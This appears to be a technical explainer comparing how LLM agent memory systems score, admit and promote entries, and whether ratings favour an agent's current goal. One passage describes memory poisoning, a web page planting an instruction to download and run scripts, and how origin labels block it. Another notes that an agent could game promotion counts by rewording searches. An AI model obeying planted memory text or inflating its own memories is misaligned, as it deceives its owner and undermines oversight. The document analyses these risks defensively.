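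In OpenClaw, importance is a whole number from 1 to 10. A process that already has a model running, such as an agent in the middle of a conversation, assigns the score once, when it creates the entry. The developers say they score entries at this point to save a model call at search time. An agent that rates an entry during a conversation therefore has the whole conversation in its context, including its current task, unlike the rater in the published Smallville prompt. As of July, the developers hadn't published a table that converts the score into a multiplier.

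Multiplying by importance, as OpenClaw does, limits how far a high rating can make up for low relevance. Under the debating agents' additive formula, a high rating put the checkout note, with a relevance of 0.3, above the invoice note, with 0.7. In OpenClaw, if the two entries were the same age, the checkout note's multiplier would have to be more than about 2.3 times the invoice note's (0.7 / 0.3). If the multiplier were proportional to the score, scores of 9 and 3 would be enough. If it ranged from 0.8 to 1.2, no pair of scores would be enough. With either multiplier, an entry with no relevance scores zero, while in CrewAI importance alone can give it a score of up to 0.4 under the architecture weights.

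Entries without a score rank neutrally, so older entries, written before the field existed, don't sink to the bottom of every search. If neutral means a multiplier of 1 and low scores go below that, an entry rated 2 ranks lower than it would with no rating, and a rater who is unsure about the invoice note would do best to leave the field empty.

The score is a short comment at the end of the entry's line in `MEMORY.md` or `USER.md`, so the owner can read and change it in a text editor, as can any program with write access to the file. A writer can also attach trigger phrases to an entry. If an incoming message matches a trigger at 0.72 or higher, OpenClaw adds the entry to the context, up to three entries per turn. For the invoice note, a trigger such as "invoice build" would be more useful than any importance score, because it specifies when the note will matter instead of how much. But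 triggers work only for entries in the two lasting files, and the agent wrote the invoice note in Monday's daily note.

### How a daily note reaches MEMORY.md

OpenClaw moves entries from the daily notes into `MEMORY.md` through a background process that its developers call dreaming, which runs at 3 a.m. by default. The light phase removes duplicates and collects candidates, the REM phase then looks for recurring themes, and only the final deep phase writes to `MEMORY.md`. An owner can also skip this process by asking for an entry directly.

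The deep phase ranks candidates by six signals, none of which is a model's importance rating. The weights below come from OpenClaw's *Dreaming* as of 23 November 2026 and were the same in June. The last two columns show invented values, each from 0 to 1, for the shop's two notes after a week in which the agent worked on checkout every day.

| Signal | Weight | What it measures | Checkout note | Invoice note |
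|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.30 | Average quality of the match when a search returned it | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Frequency | 0.24 | Number of short-term signals it has gathered | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Query diversity | 0.15 | Number of distinct queries that returned it | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Recency | 0.15 | Freshness | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Consolidation | 0.10 | Recurrence over several days | 0.8 | 0 |
| Conceptual richness | 0.06 | Density of concept tags | 0.5 | 0.5 |
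| **Weighted total** | | | **0.86** | **0.54** |

The light and REM phases can add a small boost to a candidate's total. In the nightly run, the candidate must then have a total of at least 0.8, at least three recalls and at least three distinct queries, according to OpenClaw's command-line reference *Memory* as of 9 July 2026. The checkout note's total is high enough, so it would pass if it also met both counts. The invoice note's total is too low, and if only one search has returned it, it fails both counts as well.

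A total of 0.8 is hard to reach. Without the boost, an entry with zero frequency reaches only 0.76 even if its other values are perfect, and one with zero relevance reaches only 0.70. However fresh or rich an entry is, it must also be found repeatedly by searches that it matches well.

OpenClaw's developers write that a memory is promoted "because it kept being useful, not because it was written confidently". They want curation to happen when the agent isn't busy replying, and they blame unreliable judgments at write time for most of what goes wrong in memory systems. Their example is similar to the invoice note. A user opens a dozen short sessions in a week, and the same build workaround comes up in three of them. None of the sessions marks it as worth remembering, but dreaming promotes it, and the next time the build fails the same way, the workaround comes up automatically.

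The method works less well for rare problems. As of July, recency in the ranking had a half-life of 14 days, and the maximum age for a candidate was 30 days. If a test run crosses midnight about once a month, the invoice note is unlikely to be recalled three times before it is too old. A search can still find it in the daily file, but its score there halves every 30 days. A model that scored the note on its content might have rated it as useful the first time.

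OpenClaw's default setting for dreaming changed during 2026. On 4 April, OpenClaw's *memory dreaming* described modes that ran every night, every six hours or every twelve hours, which the owner chose with a chat command. OpenClaw's *Dreaming* still described the process as disabled by default on 11 June, as did the command-line reference on 9 July. By 29 July it was enabled by default. Agents whose owners never changed the settings may therefore treat the same daily notes differently, depending on the version.

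### Keeping out text from strangers

An agent that reads web pages and group chats will write some of what it reads into its notes, and an attacker can exploit this. OpenClaw's developers give the example of a web page that tells the agent to note as important that it should always download and run scripts from a certain site. If a system had a model rate the importance of each entry, the model would have to resist that suggestion each time.

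OpenClaw avoids the question by giving every indexed entry an origin label. The label is *owner* for text the owner typed in a trusted channel, *agent* for text the agent derived from the owner's, *untrusted* for anything derived from external content, and *system* for automatic prompts. Classification code writes the label into a database column, so text in a note claiming to come from the owner has no effect. Before dreaming builds its prompt, the code removes every candidate labelled untrusted or system instead of lowering its score, so an untrusted note can't get into `MEMORY.md` by this route, however often the agent has searched for it.

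Scheduled jobs and sub-agents (helpers that the main agent starts) can't produce candidates either. The developers say this is because audits of always-on agents found that most automatically captured memories were noise of this kind, but they don't name the audits.

These origin labels are better protected than the importance score, which is stored in the text of the file. Anyone or anything that can edit the line can change a 3 to a 10 and so affect search, but such an edit can't change the origin label.

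The developers acknowledged a gap in the July version. If the owner asked the agent to summarise a web page, the summary counted as part of the owner's turn and took the owner's trust class. On 9 September, OpenClaw described a fix that treats every later message by the agent in a turn as untrusted for memory purposes once a tool returns something from the network. As a result, if the agent looks up the invoice problem online and then works out the correct explanation, that explanation is untrusted too. Similarly, when the agent saves unwritten context before a long conversation is compressed, one untrusted line makes the whole file untrusted. Neither rule stops a tool with the necessary access from writing to the files directly.

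### What the recall counts leave open

OpenClaw doesn't use an importance rating to decide which notes to promote, but the agent's present concerns can still affect promotion because it searches for what it is working on. During a week of checkout work, it will search for checkout notes on several days and in several wordings, which raises the half-done note's frequency, query diversity and consolidation, three of the six signals. Nothing raises these three for the invoice note until the tests fail again.

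Counting searches seems to give better evidence than a guess made on Monday evening, because each count records an actual search and the rules require three different queries. This method favours goals in proportion to how often they come up, which is partly what an owner would want. But it still favours current work over things that will only matter later, and there is no rating to inspect for bias. An owner can at least see why a note was promoted, since one command explains any candidate's score. Comparing these explanations for notes about goals and notes about facts would be an easy way to find out whether the goals score higher.

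The counts also don't quite measure usefulness, because an entry earns a signal whenever a search returns it, whether or not the agent uses it. In a passage dated 8 July 2026, OpenClaw documents a "shadow trial" that comes closer. It compares the outcome of a task with and without a candidate memory, labels the memory helpful, neutral or harmful, and recommends promoting, deferring or rejecting it. The trial only writes a report, so its verdict doesn't affect whether the entry is added to `MEMORY.md`.

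Ratings may also affect the counts indirectly. A search returns a limited number of results, and entries in `MEMORY.md` can carry an importance score while daily notes generally don't. If several highly rated old entries fill the top places, a relevant daily note drops out of the results and doesn't receive a signal. This effect is inferred from how the parts fit together, and its size depends on the unpublished multiplier.

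An agent could in principle promote its own notes by searching for them. The diversity signal counted "query/day contexts" in June and counts distinct queries from interactive sessions in November, so a scheduled job can't raise it by running the same search every hour. Within an interactive session, the published rules don't distinguish a search made to answer a question from one made to raise the count, and an agent could easily word three searches differently. This is a weakness in the rules, not evidence that any agent has exploited it.

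When OpenClaw puts a stored entry into the agent's context, it marks the text so that the agent's later notes can't store it again as something new. The developers write that a fact recalled a hundred times stays one fact. The mark completely blocks this copying loop, but the recalls still count towards promotion.

### The model's part in the final text

Candidates that pass the thresholds go to a model together with the current `MEMORY.md`. In July, this model rewrote the whole file, merging duplicates and retiring entries that newer ones had replaced. By November, it only chose which candidates to add or merge and which old entries to replace. The developers specify that it returns decisions, "not replacement memory prose". Code then assembles the file from the text of the original notes.

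The change prevents a second model from adding its own emphasis at 3 a.m., but a model still wrote much of that text, because the agent wrote the daily notes as it worked. If Monday's agent described the invoice problem as "an unrelated test failure, ignore for now", that phrase can reach `MEMORY.md` word for word.

The model that makes these decisions also starts with a fresh context and no tools. It reads the candidates with their origin, date, session type and source, but not the conversation in which the agent wrote them. The current task can therefore influence the model only through the candidates and what `MEMORY.md` already contains about the owner's projects.

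The model can remove entries, but by default the code rejects any rewrite that loses more than a quarter of the earlier ones. In a file of 40 entries, the model can retire up to 10 in one night. The limit applies to each rewrite separately, so in the worst case a week of nightly rewrites would leave about 13% of the original entries. OpenClaw saves the previous version before each rewrite and writes a summary of the changes for the owner, who could notice such a loss and reverse it.

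OpenClaw's developers also try to keep plans out of ordinary memory. They call storing intentions as prose in a memory file the least reliable design available. They cite the TriggerBench benchmark, where models' recall of things they were supposed to do fell sharply as the context grew, while their recall of past facts stayed nearly perfect. OpenClaw turns a request such as "remind me Friday" into a scheduled job. It stores "When the release comes up, mention the changelog" as a record with keywords that fixed code checks against each incoming message. By default, such a record expires after 90 days and fires at most three times, at least a day apart.

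The checkout note fits this scheme badly because "finish the rest, then measure" has no date and no obvious event to wait for. The agent could store it as a record that triggers a reminder when the owner mentions checkout, but the record would disappear after three reminders or 90 days, whether or not anyone had finished the work. Otherwise the note belongs with what the developers call aspirations, which stay in the text files with a review date so that dreaming can drop them or bring them up again.

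## A-MAC: a model's rating as one of five tests for storing a memory

CrewAI saves whatever facts its extraction step produces, and OpenClaw's agent chooses what to write in its daily notes. A-MAC (Adaptive Memory Admission Control) tests each drafted entry before storing it. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built the system at the business software company Workday and describe it in *Adaptive Memory Admission Control for LLM Agents*. They object that most agents either store nearly everything or leave the choice to a model, which is slow and hard to audit. A-MAC still has a model rate how useful an entry will be, but fixed code supplies four other scores that count alongside that rating.

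### Five signals and a threshold

A-MAC breaks a conversation into single facts, drops greetings and rewrites each fact so that it makes sense alone. It then gives each candidate entry five scores from 0 to 1.

- **Utility** is the model's rating. A single call asks whether the information is actionable, would help with likely follow-up questions, or records a lasting constraint or preference of the user.
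- **Confidence** measures whether the conversation supports the entry. It is the highest ROUGE-L score between the entry and any earlier turn that may contain the evidence. ROUGE-L measures how many words two texts share in the same order, so an invented detail lowers it.
- **Novelty** is 1 minus the entry's similarity to the closest entry already in the store.
- **Recency** is e^(−0.01 × hours since the fact came up), which falls to one half after about 69 hours.
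- **Content type** is a value set by pattern-matching rules. Stable information, such as preferences and identity, gets a higher value than passing states.

The system adds these up with weights that total 1, and stores the entry if the sum reaches a threshold:

admission score = w₁ × utility + w₂ × confidence + w₃ × novelty + w₄ × recency + w₅ × content type

Zhang and colleagues learn the weights from conversations in which every candidate already has a label, store or don't store. They try many combinations of weights with thresholds from 0.3 to 0.6, using five-fold cross-validation, which checks each combination on five different slices of the data. They keep the combination with the best average F1. This measure combines precision, the share of stored entries that deserved storing, with recall, the share of deserving entries that the system stored:

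F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best threshold was 0.55. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested A-MAC against their own system in *ConMem*. They give A-MAC's published weights as 0.6 for content type and 0.1 for each of the other four signals.

### One entry scored by hand

Suppose A-MAC is screening a note by the online shop's coding agent, "Invoice tests fail if a run crosses midnight". The session contains "the invoice tests fail whenever a run crosses midnight". The note has eight words and the session sentence has nine, and they share seven in the same order, so the usual form of ROUGE-L gives a confidence of 2 × 7 / (8 + 9) = 0.82. If the closest stored entry has a similarity of 0.2, novelty is 0.8. If the failure came up two hours ago, recency is 0.98. With a weight of 0.1 each, these three signals add 0.26 to the note's score.

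The rest depends on the model's utility rating and the content type. Zhang and colleagues don't list the values their rules assign, so the table shows the total score for three possible values.

| Content type | Utility 0 | Utility 0.3 | Utility 1 | Does A-MAC store it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.54 | Never |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.60 | Only if utility is about 0.5 or more |
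| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.66 | Always |

A model focused on the checkout work might well rate the invoice note's utility at 0.3, which would keep the note out only in the middle row. Utility adds at most 0.1 to the total, so it decides only those entries that the other four signals leave just below the threshold. Content type matters far more. An entry whose content type scores under 0.25 can't get in even with full marks on everything else, and one that scores above about 0.92 gets in with zeros everywhere else.

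This greatly limits how far the model's present concerns can affect admission, whatever the model sees when it rates. Zhang and colleagues don't specify whether the utility prompt includes the conversation. Its question may favour some goal-related entries, since "Finish the rest, then measure" is plainly actionable, but only by 0.1 at most. Recency could also favour present work, but if A-MAC scores entries soon after they come up, nearly all of them have a recency close to 1, so it does little to distinguish them.

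A-MAC also uses the score to settle contradictions. If a new entry is more than 0.85 similar to an old one but differs in content, the system merges them in favour of the new one only if it scores higher. A correction starts at a disadvantage because its similarity to the old entry puts its novelty below 0.15, while the old entry may have had a high novelty score when it was stored. Under the published weights, this gap changes the total score by less than 0.1, but a correction and the entry it corrects will often have the same content type, so a difference that small can determine which scores higher.

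### The LoCoMo experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested A-MAC on 30 conversations from LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations. These covered personal assistance, technical support and research, and contained roughly 1,500 candidate entries. They tuned the weights on 70% of the data and used 15% for validation and 15% for the final test. A local model, Qwen 2.5, gave the utility ratings.

| Method | Basis for storing an entry | Precision | Recall | F1 | Milliseconds per entry |
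|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 30% chance | 0.278 | 0.278 | 0.278 | under 1 |
| MemGPT | Recency and model-judged importance | 0.316 | 0.333 | 0.324 | 2,765 |
| MemoryBank | Recency, relevance and importance | 0.368 | 0.583 | 0.452 | 2,843 |
| Equal weights | A-MAC's five signals at 0.2 each | 0.362 | 0.694 | 0.476 | 2,916 |
| A-mem | Attributes written by a model | 0.371 | 1.000 | 0.541 | 3,831 |
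| A-MAC | Five signals with learned weights | 0.417 | 0.972 | 0.583 | 2,644 |

A-MAC had the best F1 and took 31% less time than A-mem, which makes several model calls per entry. The figures in the table all fit a test set with 36 entries worth storing. If that is right, A-mem stored all 36 along with 61 others, and A-MAC stored 35 along with 49 others. A-MAC would then have stored 12 fewer useless entries and missed one useful one, which is an improvement, but the ranking depends on a small number of entries.

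The comparison also somewhat favors A-MAC, because its weights came from LoCoMo's own labels, while MemGPT used the weights from its original paper. The table does not include a system that stores everything, but the threshold test on the tuning data approximates one. At thresholds of 0.30 and 0.40, A-MAC apparently admitted every candidate and reached an F1 of 0.529, compared with 0.571 at the best threshold. A system that stores everything could therefore get most of A-MAC's score.

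Zhang and colleagues also split the test set by subject, and report an F1 of 0.482 for personal conversations and 0.338 for professional ones. They conclude that the weights carry over between the two. But the professional score is low, and professional conversations are the closest to a coding agent's work. Both scores are also below the main result of 0.583, which doesn't fit, because F1 for a whole test set has to lie between the F1 scores of its two parts.

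### What the ablation implies about the model's rating

To see what each signal contributes, Zhang and colleagues removed them one at a time.

| Signal removed | F1 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Content type | 0.476 | −0.107 |
| Novelty | 0.555 | −0.028 |
| Utility | 0.560 | −0.023 |
| Confidence | 0.568 | −0.015 |
| Recency | 0.570 | −0.013 |

Removing the model's rating lowers F1 about a fifth as much as removing the content-type rules does. The rating takes 2,580 of the 2,644 milliseconds that A-MAC needs for each entry. Without it, A-MAC would need about 64 milliseconds and would still have a higher F1 than A-mem, the strongest competing system in the test. Given these results, a developer could reasonably drop the model call.

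The ablation shows that, on these conversations, a rating at write time added little to a crude rule about what kind of statement an entry is. It doesn't show that models can't judge what will be useful. The utility prompt asks about lasting preferences and constraints, which the content-type rules also reward, so the two signals probably overlap, and removing one would make little difference even if it were useful by itself. The experiment has no version that uses utility alone. It also used only one model, and a stronger one might rate better.

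### Learned weights and the benchmark's idea of usefulness

The weight of 0.6 on content type comes from LoCoMo, whose labels are based on tasks that require remembering earlier conversation. If those tasks ask mostly about people's lives and tastes, a rule that favours preferences and identity will predict the labels well. The invoice note is neither a preference nor about anyone's identity. A pattern matcher could also easily mistake "tests fail" for a temporary state, although the fault will recur until someone fixes it.

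*ConMem* tests A-MAC on different labels, which are users' own decisions about whether an assistant should store each of 1,079 candidate memories. The users wanted 72.2% of them stored. ConMem's Macro-F1, the average of the F1 for storing and the F1 for refusing, was 65.31%. A-MAC scored 15.40 points lower, at about 50%, and storing everything would score about 42%. The size of the gap is uncertain because the conversations around the memories are synthetic and the test comes from a competitor. A gap is still what one would expect if A-MAC's weights fit one benchmark's definition of usefulness better than they fit users' wishes.

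Instead of rating a memory, ConMem tests it on three imagined future requests: one where the memory should help, one where it should make no difference, and one where a detail has changed so that the memory could do harm. A model answers each request with and without the memory, and further model calls judge which answer is better and whether the memory caused the difference. A memory gains a point for helping where it should and loses a point and a half for causing harm in the risky case. This would catch the mistake of storing "user is strictly vegetarian" after the user booked dinner for a vegetarian colleague. However, the method takes at least a dozen model calls per entry, and its accuracy of 75.16% is only three percentage points better than always storing. The requests are also a model's guesses, so a model that has just read a long session about checkout may well imagine more requests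 about checkout.

In other systems, the designers define by hand what counts as useful. *AMU* (Hwang and Diao, 2026) bases its admission gate partly on A-MAC's, but multiplies the signals instead of adding them. A small model marks whether an input contains reusable personal information, and a "no" makes the whole product zero. A single judgment by a model can therefore block storage, whereas in A-MAC it has a tenth of the total weight. The gate suits a personal assistant, but read literally, it would reject both of the shop's notes, since neither is about the user.

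Agreement with the labels also doesn't measure whether the agent later answers better. *MemRouter* (2026) compares storage policies by scoring the agent's answers, using the same model and the same search for each policy. Storing every turn of the conversation was the upper bound, with an answer F1 of 53.7, against policies that stored about 62% of turns. A filter can save space and time, but in that comparison it couldn't improve the answers.

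### Memory Worth: counting what happens after use

A-MAC and ConMem both reach their verdict before any later instance has used the entry. Simsek proposes to wait for evidence. Each entry carries two counters. When the agent finishes a task, the system looks up which entries it had retrieved and adds a share of credit to each one's success or failure counter, for example one eighth each if there were eight. Then:

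Memory Worth = success credit / (success credit + failure credit)

An entry that no search has returned gets a Memory Worth of 0.5. If the agent retrieved the invoice note in ten equally weighted tasks and seven of them succeeded, the note's Memory Worth is 0.7. The system keeps both counters because 80 successes out of 100 give the same ratio as 8 out of 10 but more certainty. In Simsek's experiments, an entry with at least 10 retrievals counts as high-value above 0.60 and low-value below 0.40.

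OpenClaw's recall counts favor entries that come up often. Memory Worth is a ratio, so retrieving a checkout note fifty times in a week doesn't raise its score unless the tasks go well. Frequent retrieval does get an entry past the minimum sooner, while the rarely retrieved invoice note may remain "uncertain" for months.

Simsek proves that, under certain assumptions, an entry's Memory Worth converges to the probability that a task succeeds when the agent has retrieved that entry. He then simulated 100 memories with known usefulness, drew eight at random for each task, and set the chance of success to their average usefulness plus some noise. After 10,000 tasks, the ranking by Memory Worth correlated with the true ranking at 0.89, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Scores that never change had a correlation of 0. Simsek acknowledges that this is the best case. After 2,000 tasks, when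 the agent had retrieved each memory about 160 times, the correlation was 0.66. An entry retrieved once a week would take about three years to reach that count.

Three further simulations break the assumptions, and in two of them the method fails badly:

- **Hard tasks.** Some very useful memories came up only in hard tasks, which usually fail. The correlation fell to −0.33, so the ranking was worse than chance. Counting hard tasks alone brought it back to only 0.14.
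- **Company.** A nearly useless memory that the agent always retrieved together with an excellent one ended with the same score, about 0.49. The two separated clearly only when the useful one appeared alone in about 30% of tasks.
- **Feedback.** Simsek let the scores influence which memories the agent retrieved, which could have locked in the early favourites. The correlation stayed at about 0.90, because popular memories lost their standing when they led to failures.

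The hard-task result is a problem for the invoice note, because the agent would retrieve it mainly when a build is already failing. The note could be correct every time and still be associated with failed tasks.

In a final experiment, Simsek used real sentences and an ordinary embedding search, with a keyword match in place of a live agent. The score of an outdated statement about Czechoslovakia fell from 0.97 to 0.17 after the questions changed. But a general note on Python lists, which was useless for the questions, finished at 0.77, the same score as the note that answered them.

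### When the outcome is a poor witness

Memory Worth needs a result that can be checked, such as whether a coding agent's code passes its tests. An agent that drafts strategy memos has no such result, and if it reports its own success instead, the counters record the agent's rating of its own work.

Even a reliable pass or fail is weak evidence about a single memory. *Delivered, Not Used* (2026) checks, in individual runs, whether the agent used a memory and whether it helped. The agent failed 89 of the 383 runs in which a memory helped and passed 5 of the 16 in which one did harm. About two thirds of the helpful cases came from tasks that the agent always solved without memory, so success on them shows nothing about the memory. Adding memory also turned about as many failures into passes, and passes into failures, as rerunning the agent without memory did. Counters like Simsek's would need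 many repetitions to detect a memory's effect amid that much noise and, like OpenClaw's recall counts, would credit entries that the agent retrieved but ignored.

*Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Reddy, 2026) uses task outcomes to help decide which memories to delete. Its system, TraceRetain, scores each stored record of a past task by features such as whether the task succeeded, how often the agent has retrieved the record, and how much it seemed to help later. No model rates importance. When the store exceeds 50 records, the system drops the lowest-scoring ones. Reddy tested it with gpt-5-mini on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household chores. Over 100 tasks, averaged across two runs, the agent solved 86 without memory, 97.5 with TraceRetain's fixed weights, and 96 with a rule that drops the oldest record first. The difference between the last two is too small to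 be meaningful.

TraceRetain stood out only after Reddy added three failed attempts to the store for each real record. The share of relevant records among the top five search results then fell from 15.8% to 3.8% when the system dropped the oldest records first, but only from 16.9% to 16.6% with TraceRetain's tuned weights. The agent solved 97 of 100 tasks with those weights and 94 when the oldest were dropped first, a difference that is again within the margin of error. Reddy describes the test as built to favour his method, because the added records were failures and the score penalises failures. Tracking outcomes seems worthwhile for a store full of recorded failures, but dropping the oldest records first did as well with a clean store on tasks this easy.

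### AdaMem: letting the user say what to write

AdaMem, a system from June 2026, uses feedback from the user to decide what to store. The paper argues that what deserves storing depends on the task, the topic and the person, so no single notion of importance fits every situation. AdaMem keeps a memory policy in ordinary language for each context and revises it from periodic feedback. A model follows the policy when choosing what to extract from later conversations.

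The developers tested AdaMem on five simulated ten-week stories. Each story has six recurring personas with different preferences about what to remember, and ends with 100 questions. Averaged over two extraction models and two kinds of feedback, AdaMem answered 84.35% of questions correctly, compared with 80.0% for Mem0, a widely used memory system without such policies. AdaMem's store was also 9.27% smaller. In a larger test with 20 stories, AdaMem's advantage shrank to 1.45 points, which was within the margin of error, and it was ahead in 12 of the 20.

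Feedback improved the policies a good deal, bringing them close to the preferences that the developers had written for each persona, but the model that wrote the memories didn't follow the policies reliably. The developers call this a gap between learning and execution. The model got better at keeping what the policies specified, but improved much less at leaving out unwanted related material. The needed evidence appeared among the top five search results for 64.6% of questions, up from 54.2% with Mem0. But 35.2% of the top five results concerned the wrong persona, slightly more than Mem0's 31.1%.

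AdaMem accepts instructions like "for this client, remember deadlines but not small talk", but it relies on a model to follow them in the middle of a conversation, when anything on the current topic can look worth keeping. A plain rule such as A-MAC's content-type score avoids this problem but can't take such instructions.

A user's policy can also reflect the user's present concerns. Suppose the shop's owner tells the agent during the checkout week to record anything about page speed and ignore test failures. The agent would follow that instruction and leave out the invoice note. AdaMem accepts well-formed policy changes without first checking how they affect later answers, and its developers list retiring a preference when its task ends as an unsolved problem. Until someone revises the instruction, the agent could keep leaving out notes about test failures long after the checkout page is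 fast.

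## Are entries about the current goal rated higher?

When an owner tells an agent to record page speed and ignore test failures, anyone who reads the instruction can see that it favours the current work. Importance ratings can do this less visibly. If developers tell the model to rate entries by how much they help with a goal, the half-finished checkout note should outscore the note about the invoice tests, as the developers intended. If they tell it only to rate importance, it may still give goal-related entries higher scores. There is almost no direct evidence on whether models do this.

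### Prompts that ask about the goal

Mesa-LLM rates entries by how much they help with a task, and its prompt defines each grade from 1 to 5. A 5 is for essential new information that strongly affects a decision, a 3 is for useful information the task could do without, and a 1 is for an entry with nothing applicable to the current problem. The prompt also includes an instruction to ignore style, grammar and tone, so dramatic wording shouldn't raise the grade if the model follows that instruction.

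The model has to infer the task from the latest entries, and it also sees the grades those entries received. The earlier entries are poorly labeled, because the code puts the phrase "previous memory entries" between them but never before the first one. If the last five entries are all about the checkout page and have grades of 4 and 5, a model would reasonably conclude that checkout entries deserve similar grades. High grades for current work could then lead to more high grades, though nobody has measured this.

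A high grade affects retrieval for a long time in this system. Suppose an agent stores one entry per step, its store holds the full 200 entries, and the grades cover the whole scale. After rescaling, a 5 adds 1.00 to the retrieval score and a 2 adds 0.25, so a checkout entry graded 5 outranks a brand-new entry graded 2 until the checkout entry is about 128 steps old. This is sensible in a simulation with one task from start to finish. If the task changes, the old grades stay, and the entries don't record which task their grades refer to.

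Fixed code can reward goal relevance too. In *SCM* (2026), a memory system that consolidates entries in a sleep-like phase, the formula is:

importance = 0.30 × novelty + 0.20 × strength of emotion + 0.35 × task relevance + 0.15 × repetition

Task relevance is the similarity between the embedding of a stored concept and the embedding of the current conversational goal. If the checkout note has a similarity of 0.8 to the goal and the invoice note has 0.2, the checkout note scores 0.21 higher on this term. The invoice note would need to be 0.7 more novel to make up the difference, and even the strongest emotion would add only 0.20. The developers gave task relevance the largest weight because it tracked recall accuracy most closely on their benchmarks, but relevance to the current goal may not predict what later sessions need.

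The goal in the prompt may also belong to someone other than the agent. The rating prompt in *Hierarchical Memory Orchestration for Personalized Persistent Agents* (2026) gives the model a description of the user and one record of an interaction. One of its three criteria, "Goal Projection", favours records that link the session to the user's ongoing projects or multi-step work. A coding agent's goal is usually the same as its user's, since speeding up the checkout page is what the user asked for. The two would differ if the agent had picked up an aim that its user doesn't share. As the prompt is written, an entry would not be rated higher for relating to that aim, unless the model mistook the aim for the user's.

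Some prompts probably lower the scores of current work. The *SF-AMS* (2026) prompt assigns 30% of the score to stability, meaning whether the information stays valid for a long time, and lists "current projects" under short-term preferences. Another 25% depends on whether the memory concerns the user's core identity, and 10% on its emotional intensity. A model that follows these percentages would rate "the user is allergic to peanuts" far above "finish the checkout speed-up". If SF-AMS were found to keep emotional or identity-related memories longer, that would reflect the prompt and wouldn't show what the model prefers without such instructions.

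### The Digital Me comparison

*Towards the "Digital Me"* (Coll, Lauer-Schmaltz and colleagues, 2025) describes a chat system that answers on behalf of a particular person. The system keeps a profile of the person, including a field for short-term and long-term goals, and a stream of memories from conversations and a fitness tracker. OpenAI's model GPT-4o rates each memory from 0 to 10 for how much it matters to this person. The rating prompt includes profile details such as the person's life situation and preferences, and may or may not include their goals.

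The retrieval score weights the rating, recency and relevance equally. For each reply, the system selects the 25 highest-scoring memories from the stream and 10 from the profile.

To check the ratings, the researchers had GPT-4o and 73 people aged 18 to 70 rate the same 22 example memories. The people read the same background as the model and were told to empathise with the person. GPT-4o's ratings fell within one standard deviation of the human average, so they were no further from it than a typical participant's.

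That is a useful result for a system that imitates a person, but it can't show whether goal-related memories are rated higher. Coll and colleagues didn't use matched memories or compare the ratings of goal-related memories with the rest. A memory of planning a concert trip and a memory of a bad night's sleep differ in much more than whether they involve a goal. The people and the model also had the same background. If knowing someone's goals leads everyone to rate memories about those goals higher, both sets of ratings would rise together and still agree.

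One standard deviation is also a wide margin. If individual human ratings had a standard deviation of 2 points, a model that added 1.5 points to every goal-related memory could still fall within the margin each time. But the average of 73 ratings is much more precise than any single rating, with a standard error of 2 / √73, or about 0.23 points, so this model would be more than six standard errors above the human average.

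Asking GPT-4o to rate the 22 memories again without the profile would have shown how much the profile affects the scores. The researchers' other evidence is a demonstration chat with a fictional tech enthusiast called Martin. It doesn't isolate the importance rating either, because it compares the whole system with a model that has no information about Martin's recent life.

### Prompts that ask only for importance

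Many prompts don't mention a goal. *AURA*'s is "Rate the importance of this event 1–10". The published Smallville prompt doesn't name a goal either, although the released code may show the model what the character is busy with. In *Learning What to Remember*, Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026) object that the fixed scores in Generative Agents reflect general salience, not whether a memory holds the evidence for a particular question.

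A model could still favour goals under such a prompt because the goal is elsewhere in its context window. The closest controlled experiment comes from finance. In *Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth* (Cao, Jiang and Xu, 2026), GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, read transcripts of large American companies' earnings calls and scored each company's business sentiment from −1 to 1. One version of the prompt added a sentence explaining that the score would later help predict the company's stock return. Everything else was identical.

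The researchers then compared the returns of the fifth of companies with the highest scores and the fifth with the lowest. In the months before the model's knowledge cutoff in October 2023, the difference was 1.55 percentage points a month with the additional sentence and 1.07 without it. After the cutoff, the differences were almost the same, at 2.27 and 2.24. Cao and colleagues conclude that the sentence led the model to fit its scores to patterns from its training data, which stopped helping after the cutoff.

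So one sentence about purpose can change a score that should depend only on the text. This doesn't establish that an agent rates entries about its goal higher, because Cao and colleagues measured how well the scores predicted returns, and being told what a score is for is different from having a goal. They suspect that a model can also infer a purpose from earlier prompts and the framing of a task, but they didn't test this. An agent in the middle of checkout work has plenty of such cues.

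The wording of an entry could also raise its score. In zeroclawlabs, an assistant written in Rust, a rule scores memories when no model is available for consolidation. The rule assigns a base score by category, such as 0.7 for core memories and 0.3 for daily ones, and raises it if the text contains certain words, including "decision", "critical", "must" and "always". "We must finish the checkout speed-up" can therefore score higher than "Finish the checkout speed-up", although both state the same aim.

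Models used as judges have similar biases. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) lists several, including preferences for longer answers, for more detail even when it is unnecessary, for a warm tone, and for references to authorities. If an agent writes about its goals at greater length or with more feeling than about other things, these biases alone could raise the scores of goal-related entries.

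### What researchers have measured

No published study seems to have asked a model to rate matched entries with and without a goal. *Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations* (Gao, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) has the nearest measurement. It uses Smallville-style simulations where every agent has an explicit goal, such as hosting a coffee tasting. Whenever certain agents had to make a decision, including how important a new memory was, GPT-4o produced three options and ranked them. One of eight software engineers then picked the best option or wrote a different one.

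The engineers' choice of importance score matched GPT-4o's top choice 29.3% of the time, the lowest agreement among the six kinds of decision. A random choice would match about 33% of the time, and Gao and colleagues note that chance agreement should be even higher for importance scores because there are few possible scores.

People and the model clearly disagreed about importance, but the figure doesn't show whether the model rated goal-related memories too high or too low. GPT-4o and the engineers both saw the agent's goal, and the engineers were told to consider whether an option advanced it. Only one engineer judged each decision, so it is also unclear how often two people would have agreed. Gao and colleagues worry that poor scores could rank goal-critical memories too low and make agents forget arrangements, which is the opposite of a model giving its aims too much space in its memory.

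The study also tested how much the scores affect behaviour. The researchers gave five models an improved importance rater, left everything else unchanged, and had other models grade the agents' behaviour on five measures. The grades rose in 14 of the 25 comparisons and fell in 11, never by more than 0.22 on a five-point scale. Fine-tuning the smaller models on the engineers' choices for all six kinds of decision raised grades by as much as 1.14. Importance ratings seem to have mattered little in these three-day simulations, though they might matter more in a memory store that deletes low-rated entries.

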